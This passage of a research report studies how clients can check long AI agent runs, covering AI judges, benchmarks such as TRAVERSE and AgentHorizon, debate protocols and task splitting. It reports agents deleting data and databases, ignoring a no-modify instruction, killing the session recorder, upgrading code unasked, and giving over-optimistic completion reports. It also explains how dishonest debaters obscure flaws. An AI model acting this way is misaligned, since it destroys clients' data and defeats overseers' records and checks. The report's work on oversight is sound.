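Long runs also give agents more opportunities to fix their mistakes. Rahman and colleagues found that agents still solved the task in 72% of the software runs that contained a wrong step, but in only 19% of such runs in computer use.

They attribute the difference to feedback. When an agent writes faulty code, a test may fail or the program may crash with an error message, and the agent can keep changing the code until the test passes. Terminal tasks often provide less feedback of this kind. Noticing a mistake seemed to help little, since within each area, agents that noticed theirs recovered about as often as those that didn't.

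The researchers didn't run the same tasks with and without tests, and they describe these results as directional. The software tasks may have been easier to begin with, and some of the mistakes may have been harmless. But feedback is a plausible explanation, and it fits the port of Bun, where agents started with code that didn't compile and ended with every test passing.

Mistakes don't have to build up over a longer run if the agent uses feedback to fix them faster than it makes them. Suppose an agent makes one mistake every 100 steps, its tests can detect 95% of these mistakes, and it fixes each detectable mistake an average of 20 steps after making it. The finished work will then contain an average of about 0.2 detectable mistakes, whether the run has 1,000 steps or 10,000.

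The other 5% of mistakes do build up, because nothing prompts the agent to fix them. On average, there will be 0.5 of them after 1,000 steps and 5 after 10,000, when they make up 96% of the mistakes that are left. A client who checks the work with the same tests as the agent will see almost nothing wrong, however many steps the agent took. To find the remaining mistakes, the client needs a check that the agent didn't have.

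### Harm in runs that succeeded

Tests usually check whether the agent did what the client asked, so the agent may get no signal from them to undo a harmful side effect. Rahman and colleagues looked for unsafe actions in every run, including those where the agent had solved the task. They used a keyword search to find candidates, then had an AI judge read the whole trajectory and decide whether each action was necessary, whether it could be reversed and whether the agent had acknowledged the risk.

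The judge found 65 unsafe actions. None was necessary for the task, and 75% were irreversible. The most common were overwriting files (19 cases), deleting data (17) and destroying databases (13). One run was scored as solved even though the agent, after running out of disk space, deleted the largest directory it could find, which held the only copy of a long-running experiment.

Many of these actions came late in long runs, when the agent was short of space or other resources. This suggests that longer runs may have more risk per step as well as more steps, although the researchers don't report how the rate of these actions changed with run length.

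One of the study's two AI judges found an irreversible, destructive action in 3 of the roughly 1,150 solved runs (0.3%), while the other counted 14 such runs (1.2%). Across all the runs, there were 65 unsafe actions, or about one per 1,200 steps, more than eight times the rate in the example above. But the agents used models from 2025 and worked in test environments, so these results are a weak guide to how current agents behave on a company's real systems.

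Of the unsafe actions, 54% were on steps labelled correct. A reviewer looking for whatever made the task fail could easily miss them, because an unsafe action, such as deleting a directory to free up space, may help the agent finish. To catch these actions, the reviewer has to check separately whether each step damaged anything the task didn't require the agent to touch.

### What an outcome check can never see

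Some side effects remain in the final state, and an outcome check misses them only because it doesn't cover them. The missing index on the payments tables is one example. In another case from Wang, Bai and colleagues, an agent was told early on not to modify sensitive system files. It later ran a script that deleted one of the administrator's settings files, although the instruction was still in its context. A broader check could find both changes.

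Finding a deletion usually requires a record of the system from before the run, because a directory that the agent deleted looks the same afterwards as one that never existed. If the client takes a snapshot of the whole system at the start and another at the end, a program can list every file and setting that differs. The effort of reviewing that list depends on how much the run changed, not on how many steps the agent took.

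Other side effects don't show up in the final result. Suppose the agent gets stuck on a login problem during the migration and makes the customer database readable by anyone on the internet. An hour later, it fixes the login problem and restores the original setting. Or suppose it sends the customer records to an outside website to convert their dates, then imports the result. In either case, the final database can be identical to one produced by an agent that never exposed the data.

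If a careful run and a reckless run end in the same final state, an outcome check will give them the same verdict. A larger test suite or a more skilled reviewer can't change this, because the final state contains nothing that distinguishes the two runs.

The website's owner could find out that the site had received the records, and the company's network logs might show the transfer. But the client would have to know to check the website or the logs, because neither is part of the migrated database. The only other evidence is in the trajectory, and a longer run has more steps that might contain it.

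Agents can also damage that evidence. In one run that Rahman and colleagues studied, the agent killed the process recording its session, and the task was still scored as solved. A process check therefore needs a record that the agent can't switch off.

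## How well do AI judges find faults in long runs?

An agent that works for several days can produce far more text than a reviewer has time to read, so clients may want another AI model to read it instead. They can ask this judge whether the run went wrong, which is enough to accept or reject the work. They can also ask where it went wrong, which helps them repair it. Judges are poor at finding the exact step where a run went wrong, and some of their scores for spotting bad runs overstate their ability.

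### Whether a run went wrong, and where

Rahman and colleagues turned their labelled runs into a benchmark called TRAVERSE. It contains 1,423 runs, and people have marked the first mistake in each run that has one. Six leading models read each task and the full run, then gave the number of the step with the first mistake, or −1 if they found none.

The best judge on software runs, Gemini 3.1 Pro, identified the exact step where the mistake occurred in 26.8% of the runs that had one. Claude Opus 4.6 did so in 7.2%. On computer-use runs, GPT-5.5 did best, with 32.3%. The judges were often close. GPT-5.5, for example, came within three steps of the mistake in 48.7% of the software runs. A near miss helps a human reader, but a window of three steps on either side covers a quarter of an average software run.

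Judges seem much better at deciding whether a run contains a mistake at all. Rahman and colleagues report this as an F1 score, which combines *precision* (the share of flagged runs that really contain a mistake) with *recall* (the share of runs with a mistake that the judge flags). But when most runs contain a mistake, a judge can get a high F1 score by flagging every run without reading any. The last column of this table works out what such a judge would score:

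| Kind of run | Average steps in runs with a mistake | Best score for the exact step | Best F1 score | F1 score for flagging every run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Science | 12 | 63.2% | 80.0% | 54% |
| Software | 28 | 26.8% | 69.9% | 68% |
| Computer use | 35 | 32.3% | 88.2% | 86% |

On software and computer use, the best judges barely beat flagging every run. GPT-5.5 caught 97.8% of the computer-use runs that contained a mistake, but its precision implies that it also flagged about 80% of the runs that didn't. Balanced accuracy is a fairer measure, because flagging every run scores only 50% on it. The published figures imply that the best judge's balanced accuracy is about 84% on science, 71% on computer use and 64% on software.

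The judges also make different kinds of errors. Claude Opus 4.6 missed 68% of the software runs that contained a mistake. GPT-5.5 missed only 18% of them, but it also flagged more than half of the runs that had no mistake. A client who switched from Claude Opus 4.6 to GPT-5.5 could see the rejection rate more than double with no change in the agent's work.

These scores treat any run with a mistake as a bad run, even though agents often repair their mistakes. TRAVERSE doesn't measure how well judges assess the finished work, which may be all a client cares about.

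### Do judges get worse as runs get longer?

Rahman and colleagues say that, within each kind of task, judges locate mistakes least accurately on the longest runs, but their preprint has only a placeholder where the supporting figure should be. Its table gives weaker evidence. Judges did best on the science runs, which were short, but they did better on computer-use runs than on software runs, even though the computer-use runs were longer.

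Naming the exact faulty step also gets harder in longer runs because there are more steps to choose from. A random guess is right 10% of the time in a run of 10 steps and 1% in a run of 100, so scores could fall even if judges read long runs as well as short ones.

*AgentProcessBench* (2026) partly avoids this problem, because its judges also label each step as good or bad, and guessing a single label is no harder in a longer run. Accuracy on these labels was 3.8 to 13.5 percentage points lower on the longest quarter of runs, depending on the judge. Accuracy at finding the first error fell further, by 10.8 to 21.7 points.

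Other studies found larger gaps between shorter and longer runs. *DeFA* (2026) describes a method for locating the step that caused a failure. The method found that step in 45.8% of runs with 11 to 32 steps but only 17.2% of runs with 33 to 130. In *TRAJDEBUG*, Qi, Yin and colleagues (2026) asked seven models to find the *critical error*, the earliest step at which a correct action would have turned the failure into a success. The models found it 41.5 to 52.5% of the time in runs averaging 29 steps, where agents used tools and dealt with users, but only 7 to 17% of the time in coding runs averaging 120 steps.

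Judges don't always do worse on longer runs. *Who Broke the System?* (2026) tested a small model as the judge on one set of failed runs and found no clear relationship between a run's length and the judge's accuracy, though very long runs in another set were hard. Even in Qi and colleagues' results, six of the seven models did better on the 29-step runs than on a different benchmark whose runs averaged 9 steps.

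Length may also affect verdicts on whether a run succeeded. *Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents* (Ameur, Bouzefrane and Banerjee, 2026) cites an earlier analysis of three AI judges assessing web agents. Among runs that human experts considered successful, the judges accepted 84 to 88% of the shortest third but only 18 to 48% of the longest third. The judges may have taken length as a sign of failure, since struggling agents tend to take more steps. Ameur and colleagues didn't rerun the analysis, and they warn that it doesn't show that length alone caused the drop.

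If judges behave like this, a client can't measure a judge's error rate on short runs and assume it holds for long ones. Ameur and colleagues recommend that people check a random sample of the runs the judge has assessed. In their simulations, checking 12% of runs kept the average error in an agent's estimated success rate at about 2 percentage points. These checks correct the estimated success rate, but not the judge's verdicts on unchecked runs.

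Frontier models used as monitors also miss more in longer transcripts.

### Near misses on AgentHorizon

The hardest runs to judge may be those where the agent competently does something slightly different from what the user asked. To produce many such runs, Lù, Vattikonda and colleagues (2026), in *AGENTHORIZON*, asked people to write pairs of similar instructions that differ in one important requirement, then carry out both on a computer while recording their screens and actions. Swapping the two recordings matches each instruction with a finished job that doesn't meet it.

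For example, one instruction asks for a logo with a triangle in it. In the paired recording, a person draws a pentagon early on, then recolors and exports the design as requested. Nearly all of the recording's 115 steps look right.

The researchers collected 850 recordings in 425 pairs. Swapping gave them 850 mismatched items, and 523 correctly matched items remained after reviewers removed doubtful cases. Half of these 1,373 items have at least 121 steps, and the longest has 358.

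Judges can't do well on this benchmark by checking whether the work looks finished. When the researchers withheld the instructions, Qwen 3.6 27B called about 99% of the recordings successful, whether or not they had been swapped. In another test, the judge saw the instruction but only the final screenshot, and its balanced accuracy was 49.1%, no better than guessing. Other outcome checks might still work, since a final screenshot shows much less than the finished files would.

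GPT-5.5 did best on the benchmark's 528 harder items, with a balanced accuracy of 80.9%. It rejected 90% of the mismatched items but also 28% of the correct ones. Its balanced accuracy on the 683 easier items was 92.6%.

Judges also had to say what kind of failure they had found, and they were worst at identifying side effects. GPT-5.5 correctly identified 24.1% of unwanted side effects, compared with 77.7% of failures to achieve the main goal and 72.9% of misunderstandings. No other judge with tools identified more than 12.1% of the side effects. Claude Opus 4.7, for example, accepted one run even though the recording showed a status update going to a channel for all staff, which the instruction hadn't asked for.

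These figures understate how often the judges noticed a fault, because a judge had to both reject the item and name the right kind of failure. On the harder part, GPT-5.5 wrongly accepted only 30 mismatched items. Even if all 30 had side effects, it rejected at least 77 of the 107 items with side effects, or 72%. It usually noticed that something was wrong but described it as another kind of failure. The wrong description still matters to a client, who can fix most misunderstandings with a small edit but may have to undo a side effect outside the finished work, for instance by contacting everyone who received a message.

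Because people made all the recordings, AgentHorizon doesn't include the loops, crashes and gradual drift that are common when agents fail. It also doesn't report accuracy by length. The harder items are the ones that three other models, run eight times each, judged correctly in at most 18 of the 24 runs. They aren't much longer than the rest, with a median of 122 steps compared with 118.

### What human review cost

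AgentHorizon also gives a rare measurement of how long people take to check work from a record. Reviewers spent 212.5 hours on the 850 mismatched items, or 15 minutes per item, deciding whether each one really failed and what kind of failure it was. The paper describes the benchmark as drawn from 166 hours of recordings, which seems to mean the recordings of these 850 items. If so, each lasts a little under 12 minutes on average. If the total also includes recordings that the researchers later dropped, the average is shorter.

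This review therefore took about 28% longer than the recorded work. The reviewers also made two other passes, and all three together took 3.15 hours per recording, about 16 times the recording's length.

The comparison isn't entirely fair to the reviewers. The people who made the recordings had designed the tasks and knew what to do, so someone seeing a task for the first time would probably have taken longer. Inventing the tasks, preparing them and making the recordings took 4 hours per recording, and all the review took about 80% as long as that. A benchmark's labels also need more careful checking than most everyday work.

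Still, for tasks of about 12 minutes, checking from the record seems to have taken at least as long as doing them. This gives one point on the curve V = c × H^a, but not the exponent a, because the paper doesn't break down review time by task length. If reviewers have to watch the whole recording, a would be close to 1, and checking a long task would also take about as long as doing it, or longer. An AI judge can be more selective. For each item, GPT-5.5 opened an average of 12 screenshots, about a tenth of those in a typical recording, and cost about 40 cents.

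### Is length to blame, or difficulty?

Long runs usually differ from short ones in other ways too. Qi and colleagues examined 50 failed runs and found that longer runs contained more errors, so a judge looking for the critical error had more wrong candidates to choose from. The runs averaged 7.6 errors each, only one of which was critical, and agents later repaired 62% of the others.

People also found the long runs harder to label. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance, the annotators' agreement about the critical error was 0.91 for the 29-step runs and 0.67 for the 120-step runs. Some of the judges' answers marked wrong on the long runs may therefore be defensible. The long runs were also all coding tasks, so the type of work could explain part of the gap between short and long runs.

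AgentHorizon shows that difficulty can vary substantially between groups of items of similar length. GPT-5.5's balanced accuracy was almost 12 points lower on one group than on another with nearly the same median length. The researchers picked the harder group because other models had failed on it, so some drop was to be expected.

To separate the two causes, researchers would need to change a run's length without changing anything else. They could adapt the method from *trajectory-judge* (Mohammadi, 2026). Mohammadi generated correct runs on a simulated customer-support desk, changed one step in each to introduce a fault, and compared how often a judge flagged each version.

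Comparison with the clean version showed that a judge given only the customer's request and the final reply could not detect four types of fault. It flagged 34 to 76% of the runs with these faults, but none of the faults changed the reply, so the judge saw exactly the same text as in the clean version and flagged just as many runs without a fault. When Mohammadi told the same model to check every step, it caught all the faults of these types and flagged none of the 100 clean runs.

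A test of length could start with the same kind of pair and add the same correct, unrelated steps to both versions. If the judge then got worse at telling them apart, the added length would be the cause. The judge should only have to say whether a run contains a fault, because the chance of guessing that correctly doesn't depend on the number of steps.

Researchers could then hold the length constant and vary one source of difficulty at a time. They could place the instruction that the agent broke just before the fault in some versions and a hundred steps earlier in others. In other versions, they could vary how many errors the agent had already repaired.

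The answer would affect how clients use judges. If unrelated steps alone can distract a judge, splitting the record into shorter pieces should help. If the problem is the distance between a fault and the instruction it breaks, splitting the record could make the judge miss more faults, because the two might end up in different pieces.

### Training a judge to find mistakes

Training can make judges better at finding faults. Rahman and colleagues trained Scout, a small model with 4 billion parameters, on 1,904 runs with every step labelled correct or incorrect. A larger model first wrote an explanation for each label, and Scout learned to produce similar explanations. The researchers then rewarded Scout when its verdicts matched the labels.

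The choice of reward mattered because about 90% of the steps were correct. Averaging the share of correct steps accepted and the share of wrong steps caught would have let Scout earn half the reward on a faulty run by approving every step. The researchers multiplied the two shares instead, so a judge that catches nothing gets zero for that part of the reward. They report that Scout finds the first mistake more accurately than much larger models, even in scientific work, which it wasn't trained on. They don't tabulate its scores, so the size of the improvement is unclear.

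In reported tests, Scout chose the best of several runs at the same task. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, its choices succeeded 90.2% of the time, compared with 81.8% for a single attempt by Claude Opus 4.6. The improvement was smaller on software issues (78.0%, up from 75.6%) and biological data analysis (53.2%, up from 50.1%).

The first result is impressive for such a small model, but it amounts to seven or eight extra tasks out of 89. Most of Scout's training runs also came from terminal work. On the software issues, a single attempt by another model, Gemini 3.5 Flash, already succeeded 76.8% of the time. As with the evaluator for whole repositories, choosing the best of several runs is easier than deciding whether any of them is good enough.

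Organizing the record better can also help. Qi and colleagues built a system that keeps nearby steps in detail, summarizes distant ones and discards any suspected error unless it can quote both the error and what the error contradicts. On the 120-step coding runs, the system found the critical error 24.4% of the time, compared with 17.4% for the best model that just read the whole run. On the 29-step runs, the system found it 52.8% of the time and the model 52.5%. This suggests that the system mainly helped with problems that are worse in long runs, although it still missed about three quarters of the critical errors in the 120-step runs.

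### Letting judges use tools

In AgentHorizon, some judges received the whole recording at once, while others could search the record and open screenshots as they needed them. Tools had mixed effects on balanced accuracy on the harder items:

| Judge | Whole recording at once | With tools |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 68.6% | 80.9% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 77.4% | 77.7% |
| Qwen 3.6 27B | 77.6% | 70.4% |
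| Gemma 4 31B | 60.1% | 46.8% |

A judge with tools has to decide what to look at, and weaker models may choose badly. Gemma 4 31B opened an average of one screenshot per item. The comparison with judges that received the whole recording doesn't isolate the effect of tools, because those judges saw smaller screenshots, sometimes with four merged into one image. Scores also depend on the software that provides the tools, and Qwen 3.6 27B scored only 51.2% with a different program. Lù and colleagues therefore caution against assuming that more access to tools makes a judge more accurate.

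### Checking claims against the source files

Tools may be more useful when a judge can check the facts for itself. *VERIHARNESS* (Zhang, Han and colleagues, 2026) tested this on office work such as reports, spreadsheets and legal memos. An agent attempted each task ten times, and the same AI model then checked the results against the files the agent had worked from, without an answer key.

One part of the system looks for claims on which the ten attempts differ, and another challenges claims they all share. Suppose two attempts give a company's revenue as 100 million dollars and a third gives 120 million. The first part checks the source files and finds that the lower figure came from a draft report that a later version replaced. The second part finds that the company reports in euros, so all three attempts have the wrong currency. The system then picks the best attempt and corrects it.

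The second part is necessary because agreement between attempts does not reliably show that an answer is right. When Claude Opus 4.8 attempted tasks in banking, consulting and law ten times each, 34% of the values on which all ten attempts agreed were wrong. Where the attempts disagreed, at least one was right in 74% of cases, but the most common answer was right in only 47%.

Across five benchmarks, VeriHarness raised the average score from 47.2 to 53.4 with Gemini 3.5 Flash and from 49.6 to 56.1 with Claude Opus 4.8. Choosing an attempt, without correcting it, accounted for about 4 points of each gain. A simpler judge that could read the same files but had no procedure or checklists gained about half as much. Always choosing the best attempt would have raised the average to around 63 for both models, so VeriHarness achieved only about 30% of the possible gain from choosing.

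Zhang and colleagues don't report how these gains vary with task length. AI models did much of the grading, using criteria that the system couldn't see. The method also needs ten attempts per task, which together cost nearly $40 on average. Choosing among them cost another $1.44 with Gemini or $3.92 with Claude, so for a client who would otherwise pay for one attempt, most of the added cost comes from the other nine attempts.

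The system was much less useful when the attempts agreed. On the banking, consulting and law tasks, choosing an attempt gained 6.1 points where the attempts gave different answers and 0.6 where they gave the same one. The system never rejected a shared claim that was right, but it accepted many that were wrong. In about 70% of those cases, the judge confirmed a correct earlier result but didn't check the later step that contained the error.

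Zhang and colleagues also let the model write its own checklists after seeing which of its verdicts on practice tasks were wrong. On new tasks of the same kinds, these checklists raised scores by 11.0 points on one benchmark and 5.7 on another, compared with no checklists. One rule it wrote was that getting the same number as all ten attempts doesn't confirm the number is right.

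## Can long work be divided so that each check stays small?

If judges struggle with long runs, a client could divide a long job into short ones and check each one. Suppose the company splits the 160-hour migration into 20 parts of 8 hours. If each part takes an hour to check, the client needs 20 hours, and would need 40 for a job twice as long. Checking time then grows in proportion to the work, so the exponent a is 1.

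Dividing the migration saves checking time only if checking it whole would take longer than the 20 separate checks combined. With an exponent of 1.3, checking it whole would take 49 hours, so dividing it saves 29. With an exponent of 0.5, checking it whole would take about 4.5 hours, and the separate checks would take more than four times as long. There is therefore little point in dividing work whose result is easy to check, such as a sudoku.

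### Twenty parts and 190 pairs

The estimate of 20 hours also assumes that the parts don't interfere with each other. Twenty parts form 190 pairs (20 × 19 ÷ 2), and 40 parts form 780. If a reviewer needed 15 minutes to check each pair for conflicts, the review would take another 47.5 hours for 20 parts and 195 hours for 40.

Software engineers avoid most of this work by agreeing on an *interface* for each part, which states what the part receives and what it must deliver. For example, the interfaces might require the part that moves customers to give each one a unique ten-digit number, and the part that moves orders to attach one of these numbers to every order. A reviewer can then check each part against its own interface instead of against the other 19 parts. The number of checks grows only in proportion to the number of parts, if the interfaces cover every way one part can affect another.

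### Narrowing a dispute to one step

Even with good interfaces, the client has 20 parts to check. Debate is a method for checking far less. Two AI models argue about an answer until they narrow their disagreement to a single step, and a judge examines only that step.

Suppose a model called Alice adds up eight invoices for $10, $20, $30 and so on up to $80, and reports a total of $370. The correct total is $360, and a second model, Bob, flags Alice's total as wrong.

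1. Alice has to give the running total after four invoices. She says $100, which is right, so Bob disputes the second half of the sum.
2. Alice gives the running total after six invoices as $220. It is really $210, so Bob disputes the fifth and sixth invoices.
3. Alice gives the running total after five invoices as $150, which is right. The only disputed step left is her claim that $150 plus $60 is $220.

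The judge does this one addition and rules against Alice. Lying about other running totals instead would not have helped her, because if a sum starts correctly and ends wrongly, at least one half must contain a mistake. If her total had been right and she had answered honestly, any step Bob chose would have been correct. Each round halves the disputed part, so a dispute over a million invoices would take 20 rounds and still end with one addition.

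*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) extended this idea to work that involves human judgment. In its example, a researcher asks a model to combine the existing studies on whether caffeine helps college students learn. One step is to leave out studies with clear flaws, and a person has to decide what counts as a clear flaw.

Their main theorem is that if a procedure of T steps, some of which ask for a human judgment, could settle a question, then a debate can settle it with a fixed number of human judgments, however large T is. The honest debater does work that grows only slightly faster than T, and wins even against an opponent with unlimited computing power. "Doubly efficient" refers to these limits on the work of both the judge and the honest debater. In V = c × H^a, the exponent a is zero for human checking.

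The theorem rests on some strong assumptions:

- A person with enough time could have checked the whole argument, step by step.
- The debaters can accurately predict what people would say about any step.
- People's judgments are correct, and the same question always gets the same answer.

A second theorem relaxes the last assumption, because people often disagree. Alice gives the probability that a person would say a study has a clear flaw, such as 75%. If Bob disputes this, the judge asks a sample of people and compares their answers with her figure. The number of judgments needed grows with K², where K measures how sensitive the conclusion is to the probabilities of the individual judgments. If each of these shifts by at most ε, the probability of the final answer shifts by less than K × ε. The debate reaches the right verdict at least 60% of the time, and taking the majority verdict of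 repeated debates makes the result more reliable.

These theorems describe how the number of judgments grows, not whether that number is practical for a client. With the constants in the published protocol, even a K of 1 requires about 20 million judgments on the disputed step. Proofs like this often use much larger constants than necessary, and Brown-Cohen and colleagues use different ones in a version they checked in Lean. But K can also grow as fast as T, in which case debate saves no human effort.

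### Flaws that nobody can find

Bob knew which half of the sum to dispute because he could add up the invoices himself. For harder questions, the 2023 protocol requires the debaters to write out a complete argument that people could check. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* points out that such an argument can be far too long to write, even when the model's own computation is short. The debaters would then have to explore small parts of an unwritten argument, and Bob might know that the conclusion was false but not where the mistake was.

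*Debate update* (Barnes and Christiano, 2020) describes experiments in which this happened. People debated physics questions in front of human judges, and a dishonest debater could often build an argument with a fatal error that was very hard to locate. Barnes and Christiano call this the *obfuscated arguments problem*.

Their simplest example concerns RSA-2048, a number that is the product of two huge primes. A quick test shows that it isn't prime, but finding its factors is infeasible. A dishonest debater claims that it is prime because it has no prime factors below some number X and none above X. The honest debater knows that at least one of these claims is false, but identifying a false one would help to factor the number. The dishonest debater can keep splitting the claims into smaller ranges, and almost every range the judge looks at will contain no factor.

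Barnes and Christiano didn't think this example would defeat a real debate, because the honest debater could explain why factoring is hard. They were more worried about ordinary arguments. A dishonest debater can choose a claim that is probably true if the answer is right and has about a 50% chance of being true if the answer is wrong. The debater argues for that claim, uses it to support the answer and repeats the process. After many rounds, the argument probably contains several false claims, but neither debater knows which they are.

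A long, honest argument can look the same to the judge as a flawed one. In both cases, one debater says that a mistake is unlikely and the other says that there is probably one somewhere. As with a long proof, spot checks will probably miss a single false step. Barnes and Christiano conclude that a judge can trust an argument only if it is small enough for random checks to find a flaw, or robust enough to survive a few flaws. An argument that none of the migration's programs will ever return a wrong total meets neither condition, because it has a separate claim for every calculation in every program, and a single false claim invalidates it.

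### Prover-estimator debate and stability

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) gives the best-developed reply. It changes the rules so that Bob doesn't have to find the flaw. Alice, the *prover*, splits her claim into smaller ones, and Bob, the *estimator*, says how likely each is to be true. Alice then picks one where she thinks Bob's estimate is too high or too low, and the debate continues on that claim until it reaches one that people can judge. She gains points if she is right about the direction of Bob's error and loses points if she is wrong.

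Suppose Alice splits a false claim into four subclaims, one of which is false, and neither debater knows which. Bob rejects the main claim and gives each subclaim a 75% chance of being true. If Alice picks one at random and says his estimate is too low, she has a 75% chance of being right and gaining 25 points, and a 25% chance of being wrong and losing 75. On average she gains nothing, so Bob can defeat her argument without knowing where the flaw is.

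Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that Bob can do this against any dishonest prover while using not much more computing power than the prover does. The number of claims at each split has to be small, because their upper limit on Bob's work includes a factor of 2^(3q), where q is the number of claims. This factor is 64 for two claims and about a billion for ten.

Bob can also cast doubt on a true argument by giving low probabilities to many of its claims. So an honest Alice is sure to win only if her argument is *stable*, meaning that small changes in the probabilities of the smaller claims can't change the conclusion much. Formally, an argument is ρ-stable if changing each smaller claim's answer with probability at most ε changes the conclusion with probability at most ρ × ε.

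Suppose that two thirds of the studies of a drug find that it works. A quarter of the favorable studies would have to be wrong to overturn that majority, so ρ is 4, however many studies there are. If a conclusion depends on every one of 1,000 steps, ρ is 1,000.

This restriction is serious for long tasks because the difference in reward between honest and dishonest answers shrinks by a factor of ρ at each level of the debate. If every step matters and Alice splits each claim in two, ρ is 2, and an argument of a million steps has 20 levels. Training would then need on the order of 2^20 debates to produce a useful signal, or about one for every step in the argument. Debate saves much more when an argument combines many pieces of evidence and still holds without some of them.

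Without stability, a dishonest prover still loses on average, but an honest one may lose too. Brown-Cohen and colleagues describe this as erring on the side of safety. For mathematical claims, which depend on every step, they suggest using Lean proofs. Their guarantee also holds on average over many questions, so it can support training a model to answer honestly, but a client can't use it to determine whether a particular migration is correct.

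The theory is still changing. An earlier version of the main theorem defined stability incorrectly, and three new co-authors found and fixed the error. *How to Avoid Debate* (2026), which studies how a judge could question a single model instead, still lists obfuscated arguments as a limitation of debate.

### A million steps without an error

A developer can also divide a task so finely that each call to a model handles a single step. Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, did this with the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which a player moves a stack of disks from one of three pegs to another, one disk at a time, without ever placing a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, the shortest solution takes 2^20 − 1, or 1,048,575, moves. In earlier tests, leading models of 2025 had usually failed with more than about six disks when they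 had to produce the whole solution themselves.

For each move, a small model, GPT-4.1 mini, received a strategy, the current position and the previous move, and returned the next move and the new position. The system kept asking the same question until one answer had three more votes than any other. It discarded answers that were very long or in the wrong format, because these were more likely to be wrong. The system completed all 1,048,575 moves without an error.

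If each answer is right with probability p and has only one wrong rival, the chance that the right answer wins a vote with a required lead of k is:

P(right) = 1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p)^k)

If p is 99.9%, the system would have almost no chance of getting through a million moves without voting. With a required lead of two, it would finish without an error about 35% of the time, and with a lead of three, 99.9%. The lead has to grow only with the logarithm of the number of steps, so the total cost grows only slightly faster than the length of the task, and people don't have to check any of the steps.

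These figures assume that different calls make independent mistakes, which was roughly true here. When Meyerson and colleagues ran the model twice on 10,000 random steps, it never got the same step wrong both times. But a few steps were unusually hard for the model, and one took 18 rounds of voting in the full run. Without the rule about length and format, the first two votes on a step would both have been wrong more often than if mistakes were independent.

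The puzzle suits this method unusually well. The strategy is known in advance and allows exactly one right move in each position, so a program can count identical answers. A short message can describe the whole position. In real programming, two good solutions rarely match word for word, and the best strategy may become clear only during the work. Agreement can also be weaker evidence in real work, as the VeriHarness tests showed. Meyerson and colleagues leave open which important problems people can divide into such small steps.

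### Building on the agent's own code

Software projects are a harder test, because each part has to work with code that already exists. In *Multi-Step SWE*, Zeng, Liu and Lin (2026) gave agents 69 projects with a total of 574 steps, 5 to 15 per project. In one project, an agent writes an interpreter for version 5.1 of the programming language Lua and then upgrades it to versions 5.2, 5.3, 5.4 and 5.5. The agent has two to four hours for each step and always continues from its own code, including any mistakes.

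The projects have the clear interfaces needed to divide the work. Each step follows a published standard, a release history or the behavior of an existing program, and the verifier checks the result almost entirely from the outside, for example by running Lua programs. Most verifiers also retest the work from earlier steps.

Claude Opus 5.5 did best, passing 56.8% of the steps but completing only 18.5% of its attempts at whole projects. All nine models failed every attempt at 38 of the 69 projects. In one group of 18 projects, the agent has to speed up a library more than a reference solution does. In 88.2% of the failed steps there, the output was correct but the code was too slow.

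Across all the models, agents passed 70.2% of the steps that followed a passed step, but only 14.1% of those that followed a failed one. As in the shorter runs that Rahman and colleagues studied, differences in difficulty could explain part of this gap. Retesting could also explain part of it, because a verifier that retests old behavior counts the same fault again until the agent fixes it. Starting each step from correct code would help show how much early mistakes matter, but Zeng, Liu and Lin haven't yet tried this.

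Parts that passed need retesting because they can stop working later. During one project, GPT-6 Astra upgraded a library called Guice without being asked, which changed how the program handled two web requests. Another agent made the same upgrade but compared the result with the original program, noticed the difference and undid the change.

But retesting increases the number of checks. If a client checks 20 parts in order and retests all the earlier ones each time, that makes 210 checks (1 + 2 + … + 20) instead of 20, and 40 parts need 820. This is manageable for an automated test suite, but not for a person who has to reread the earlier parts each time.

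### When agents check their own work

An agent could catch many of these problems by checking each part before starting the next. In *Goal-Aware Dynamic Multi-Agent Collaboration for Long-Horizon Tasks* (October 2026), Shen, Wu and colleagues examined 193 runs on 45 tasks from Terminal-Bench 2 and found that agents mostly left checking until the end. An AI model sorted everything the agents wrote into categories such as planning, acting and verifying. Verifying took up at most 14% of the output. It was nearly absent early in the runs and peaked in the final stretch. By then, a mistake may have affected everything the agent built on it.

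Agents that checked their work more tended to do better. In the third of runs that spent the smallest share of output on verification, 36% passed, compared with 74% in the third that spent the largest share. This doesn't show that more checking would have made the failed runs succeed, because an agent that never gets a program working has little to check.

The reliability of a check also depends on what the agent compares its work with. Zeng, Liu and Lin found that agents usually stopped once the public tests or their own tests passed. But an agent that misunderstands the specification will write tests with the same misunderstanding. In one project, Qwen 3.8 Max reversed the order of two inputs to an email command to match a test it had written, even though this contradicted the standard it had been given. Agents that passed the same steps had more often compared their work with something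 independent, such as an official test suite.

An agent's own report that it has finished a part is weak evidence. When agents reported a step as complete and named no problems, the verifier still failed it 57% of the time, compared with 65% for all steps. Claude Opus 5.5's reports were more informative: the verifier failed 26% of the steps it reported as complete with no problems, compared with 43% of all its steps. Agents rarely ran out of time, since only 12% of failed steps came within five minutes of the limit.

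Dividing duties among agents didn't solve the problem by itself. Shen and colleagues tested six ways of organizing a team, and the teams strayed from the goal two to five times as often as a single agent did, mostly by repeating what another agent had already tried. The researchers propose giving every agent the original instruction along with the acceptance conditions for its part, and checking both the parts and the whole.

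They also found that, late in a run, an agent needed information from only about three of the roughly 30 steps before it, which is more encouraging for division. If larger projects are similar, most of the possible pairs of steps don't matter for getting the work done. But this measures only which earlier steps an agent needed, and an unwanted side effect can connect two steps that had no reason to affect each other.

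### When every part passes but the whole fails

Suppose the part of the migration that moves customers stores their ten-digit numbers as text, such as "0000012345", while the part that moves orders stores the same number as the integer 12345. Each reviewer thinks their part matches the interface. When a program looks up the customer for an order, it finds nothing.

A test of the whole system would expose this in seconds, so the client needs one even if every part has passed. A single realistic order uses many parts at once, so the test doesn't have to check all 190 pairs separately. But it covers only the situations that somebody tries. For example, two monthly reports might each work alone but crash the server when they run at the same time.

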